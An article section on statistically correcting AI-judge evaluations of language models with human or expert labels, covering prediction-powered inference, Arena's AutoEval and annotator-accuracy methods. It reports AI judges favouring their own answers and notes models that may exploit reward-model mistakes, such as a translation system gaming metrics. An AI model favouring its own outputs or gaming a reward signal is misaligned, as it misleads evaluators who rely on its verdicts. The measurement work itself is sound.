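*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues, 2024) applied the tuned method to rankings of language models. Ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings minimise a penalty for badly predicted votes. The corrected ratings minimise the penalty on the human votes plus λ times a correction, which is the average penalty on the AI judge's votes in all the other comparisons minus the average in the shared ones. As with a win rate, the shared comparisons cancel the AI judge's systematic errors.

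The test used 3,355 MT-Bench comparisons of answers from six models, with verdicts from both humans and GPT-4. In each of 250 trials, the researchers hid a random part of the human votes, estimated the ratings from what was left, and compared them with the ratings from all the human votes. Adding GPT-4's verdicts improved the ratings by the same amount as adding 20% to 25% more human votes. For a simpler quantity, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average win rate, the gain was up to 50%.

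Because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, these gains are smaller than they sound. A 25% larger sample narrows a confidence interval by about 11%, and a 50% larger one by about 18%. The gains also depend on the quality of the cheap labels. In a separate test on proteins, a mediocre predictor increased the effective sample size by only 10%.

The researchers hid the votes at random, so the shared comparisons were representative. In practice, an evaluator has to ensure this. They also used human votes as the reference, averaging them where several people had judged the same answers. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover human preferences from fewer votes, but not that those preferences were right. Boyeau and colleagues suggest that the method could also combine crowd labels with expert ones, though they did not test this.

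Later work has mostly continued to use an AI judge in place of the crowd. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search results, where people label individual documents but the score is for a whole list. It includes a trial on a live product.

A worked example in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) shows how a correction can change a decision. A student tests a plain-writing mode on 60 items, and an AI judge scores every output out of 25 with the mode on and off. The plain version scores 0.08 points lower, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the mode seems to make no difference. The student then adds human labels for a sample of the outputs, which show that the judge's length bias affected the two versions differently. Correcting the result for this bias, without changing the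 judge, shows that the mode helps.

### Why more comparisons don't expose the bias

An evaluator could try to reduce the AI judge's bias instead. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 study by Sadman Kabir Soumik, tested nine ways of doing this on five models. Some helped considerably, and one raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the reference labels by 11.5 percentage points. But the best combination still reached only 71.0% agreement, which leaves a lot of error to measure and subtract.

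*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that a judge's bias toward a feature of the answer itself, such as its length, cannot be estimated from the judge's verdicts alone. If the verdicts follow the sum of an answer's quality and a bonus for length, one can assume a larger bonus and correspondingly lower quality for the long answers, and the predicted verdicts stay exactly the same. In 48 sets of real AI verdicts, every size of bonus fitted equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons did not help. Bias toward an answer's position can be estimated from verdicts, because the same answer can appear first or second.

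Arena's style control estimates the effect of length on votes, but only by assuming that each model has one fixed strength. Expert labels provide the information needed to estimate this effect without that assumption.

The same paper found a strong preference for long answers among cheap AI judges and none among the leading ones, so a correction measured on one judge may be wrong for another.

### AI judges that prefer their own answers

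In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. This figure is a ratio, so if people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, a judge with this tendency would choose its own in 68%. Some of the difference may come from style rather than from judges recognising their own work, because a model that favours jargon will both write it and reward it, whoever the author is.

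Poor judgement can also look like self-preference. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose between two answers almost at random, and will then often choose its own wrong one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's bad answer with another model's equally bad answer to the same question. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

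They applied this control to four earlier experiments covering 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and half of the results lost statistical significance. After the correction, Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no self-preference on open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval, but the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters still chose their own inferior answer 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 percentage points more often than another model's. Other AI models labeled the inferior answers, so some of those labels may be wrong. The judges are also older than those in use when Arena published its figure.

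The type of task probably also matters. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested four models on revisions whose success can be checked and found little or no self-preference. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, checked nine AI judges against expert annotations of more than 5,000 items and found a bias towards the judge's own answers and those of other models in its family.

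A single overall correction can't remove self-preference, whatever causes it. If a judge raises its own model's win rate by nine points and lowers those of nine rivals by one point each, the average error across the ten models is zero, because every extra win for one model is an extra loss for another. An evaluator therefore has to estimate the gap for each model separately. But if 400 expert comparisons are spread evenly over ten models, each model appears in only 80. At 25% disagreement, the standard error of each gap is then about 5.6 points, so even a nine-point bias could go undetected.

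*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) handles several such biases together by adjusting the judge's stated confidence within groups of answers. If a judge is 80% confident in answers from its own family and people prefer those answers only 70% of the time, the method lowers the confidence for that group. In tests on pairwise preferences, this reduced errors even for groups the researchers hadn't specified, and the judge predicted people's choices better. The method still needs human labels to detect where the confidence is wrong.

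### Arena's AutoEval scores

On 30 July 2026, Arena began to publish AutoEval scores, which estimate a new model's rating before enough people have voted on it. Despite the similar name, they don't use expert labels to correct votes. They use a reward model, trained on millions of past votes, to predict new ones:

1. Arena samples real prompts and the answers that other models gave to them.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
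3. The reward model scores both answers, and a formula turns the difference into a probability that voters would prefer the new model's answer.
4. Arena combines these predicted votes with the human votes on the other models and calculates a rating in the usual way.

This takes under an hour. According to Arena, the reward model predicts individual votes 8% to 10% more accurately than general AI judges such as GPT-5. To test the ratings, Arena trained a version on votes up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to models released afterwards. The predicted ranking correlated with the ranking from live votes at more than 0.98. AutoEval identified the better of two models over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart.

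Testing on later models is the right design, and the result is good enough to choose a shortlist. It is less informative about which model is best, because a correlation across more than 40 models depends mostly on separating strong models from weak ones. The top two models in the November text ranking were only seven points apart, and Arena treats models within five points of each other as indistinguishable even with live votes.

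Arena marks the scores as AutoEval and updates them when human votes arrive. The updates correct the reward model's errors in predicting votes, but not errors in the votes themselves. If voters reward flattery or overlook a dangerous dose, an accurate prediction of their votes will contain the same error.

Another risk is that developers will train models to satisfy a similar reward model. In October, Arena reported that training on 5 million of its votes, together with explicit criteria, had lifted the image model FLUX.2-dev to second place in its live ranking. People did prefer those images, but a model could also exploit a reward model's mistakes, as a translation system trained with automatic metrics probably did at WMT in 2025.

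### Finding inaccurate judges

Some older checks try to identify unreliable people instead of measuring a whole crowd's error. The simplest is to hide items with known answers among the real ones. Someone who clicks at random has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine of ten two-option items right, so a short test catches most careless workers. It is worse at catching honest mistakes, because items with undisputed answers are usually easy. An evaluator could include harder ones, such as a fluent answer with a wrong dose, but someone has to write and verify them. The check also suits paid annotation better than Arena, where visitors bring their own questions.

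In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that needs no known answers. Their example was a group of anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients before surgery. The method starts with a guess at the right answer for each item, such as the majority answer. It uses those guesses to estimate each person's error rates, then works out the answers again, giving more weight to the more accurate people. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

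People's accuracy can be calculated from how often they agree. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74% of two-option items, Ann and Cem on 66%, and Ben and Cem on 62%. Each person's score is twice their accuracy minus one. If their errors are independent and equally common for both options, the product of two people's scores equals twice their agreement rate minus one. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Ann's score squared is therefore 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, which makes her score 0.8 and her accuracy 90%. The same method gives an accuracy of 80% for Ben and 70% for Cem.

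The same agreement rates would arise if the three were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The calculation rules this out by assuming that people do better than chance, which is reasonable for careless errors but not for errors that many people share. If nine parents prefer the warm answer about aspirin and one paediatrician rejects it, the method will rate the parents as accurate and the paediatrician as inaccurate.

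### Reliable judges of the wrong quality

Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed the alternative annotator test in 2025 to decide whether an AI judge can replace human annotators. It requires at least three people who have labelled the same items. The evaluator leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the AI judge matches the remaining people at least as well as the person left out does, with a small allowance for the AI's lower cost. The AI judge passes if it meets this standard against at least half of the people.

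This standard is fairer than a fixed agreement rate because it accounts for disagreement among the annotators. But the result applies only to the panel tested, so an AI judge that looks like an adequate substitute for an expert could look like a very poor one for a crowdworker. In Narayanan's reanalysis of SummEval, the largest AI judge's relevance scores had a correlation of 0.594 with the experts' average, almost the same as a single expert's correlation with the other experts (0.595). With the crowdworkers, the AI judge's correlation was only 0.073, compared with 0.613 for a single crowdworker.

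A tempting explanation for such low correlations is noise in the human scores. Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

A panel's reliability is the share of the variation in its average scores that would recur with a similar panel. If two panels correlate at 0.40 and have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.63. In that case, much of the apparent disagreement is noise, and larger panels would agree more closely.

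On SummEval, the correction changes almost nothing because both panels' averages are already reliable, leaving little noise to remove. For coherence, the experts' average has a reliability of 0.79 and the crowdworkers' average 0.83. The two averages correlate at 0.040. Dividing by √(0.79 × 0.83) raises the correlation only to 0.049, so the crowd's scores remain almost uncorrelated with the experts'.

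The formula treats anything the members of a panel have in common as signal, including a shared mistake or a response to something other than the summary's quality. Removing noise can therefore give a clearer measurement of the wrong quality without correcting the error. Prediction-powered inference fails more safely here. Because the crowd's votes show no relationship to the expert labels, the method gives the votes no weight and produces a wide interval based on the expert labels.

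### Choosing and renewing the shared sample

The correction relies on choosing the pairs for expert labeling at random. Suppose half of all prompts are technical, and the crowd overrates model A by 12 points on those and by 2 points on the others. The true average gap is 7 points. An evaluator who sends the experts 400 prompts, 320 of them technical, will measure a gap of 10 points and correct A's win rate from 58% to 48% instead of 51%, which wrongly puts the other model ahead. The evaluator can deliberately include more technical prompts if they record the proportions and weight each type by its share of all prompts, which restores the gap of 7 points. Surge AI's review of 500 Arena votes can't serve as a correction because Surge doesn't explain how it chose the votes.

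The experts also have to be suited to the task, because the correction moves the result to their standard, including any mistakes they make. A general practitioner may be able to judge advice on a child's fever but not advice on chemotherapy. Where experts disagree about standards, as many HealthBench physicians seem to, the evaluator should decide which standard to apply before collecting labels.

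With a fixed budget, labelling more pairs once usually gives a more precise win rate than labelling fewer pairs twice. If experts agree with each other 71% of the time and the models are evenly matched, 800 labels on 800 pairs give a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with 2.1 for two labels on each of 400 pairs. But you can't measure how often experts disagree with only one label per pair, so it makes sense to have two experts label at least some pairs.

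A correction also goes out of date. Further training removed most of the gap between expert and lay readers of literary writing, so subtracting the old gap would have introduced a large new error. Arena's two reasons for retraining its reward model apply equally to a correction: users' expectations change, and the differences between leading models become subtler. An AI judge's ratings can also change with its instructions, even when the model stays the same. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), filling a judge's instructions with mostly positive examples raised the measured accuracy of answers about videos by 26.8 points on one benchmark, even though the answers were the same. The paper recommends checking the judge against people on each new kind of data.

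A small new round of expert labels can miss a change in the gap. At 25% disagreement, two rounds of 400 shared pairs can reliably detect a change only if it is about seven points or more. An evaluator who needs to detect smaller changes could send a fixed random share of each week's comparisons to experts and combine several weeks, but would then notice the changes later.
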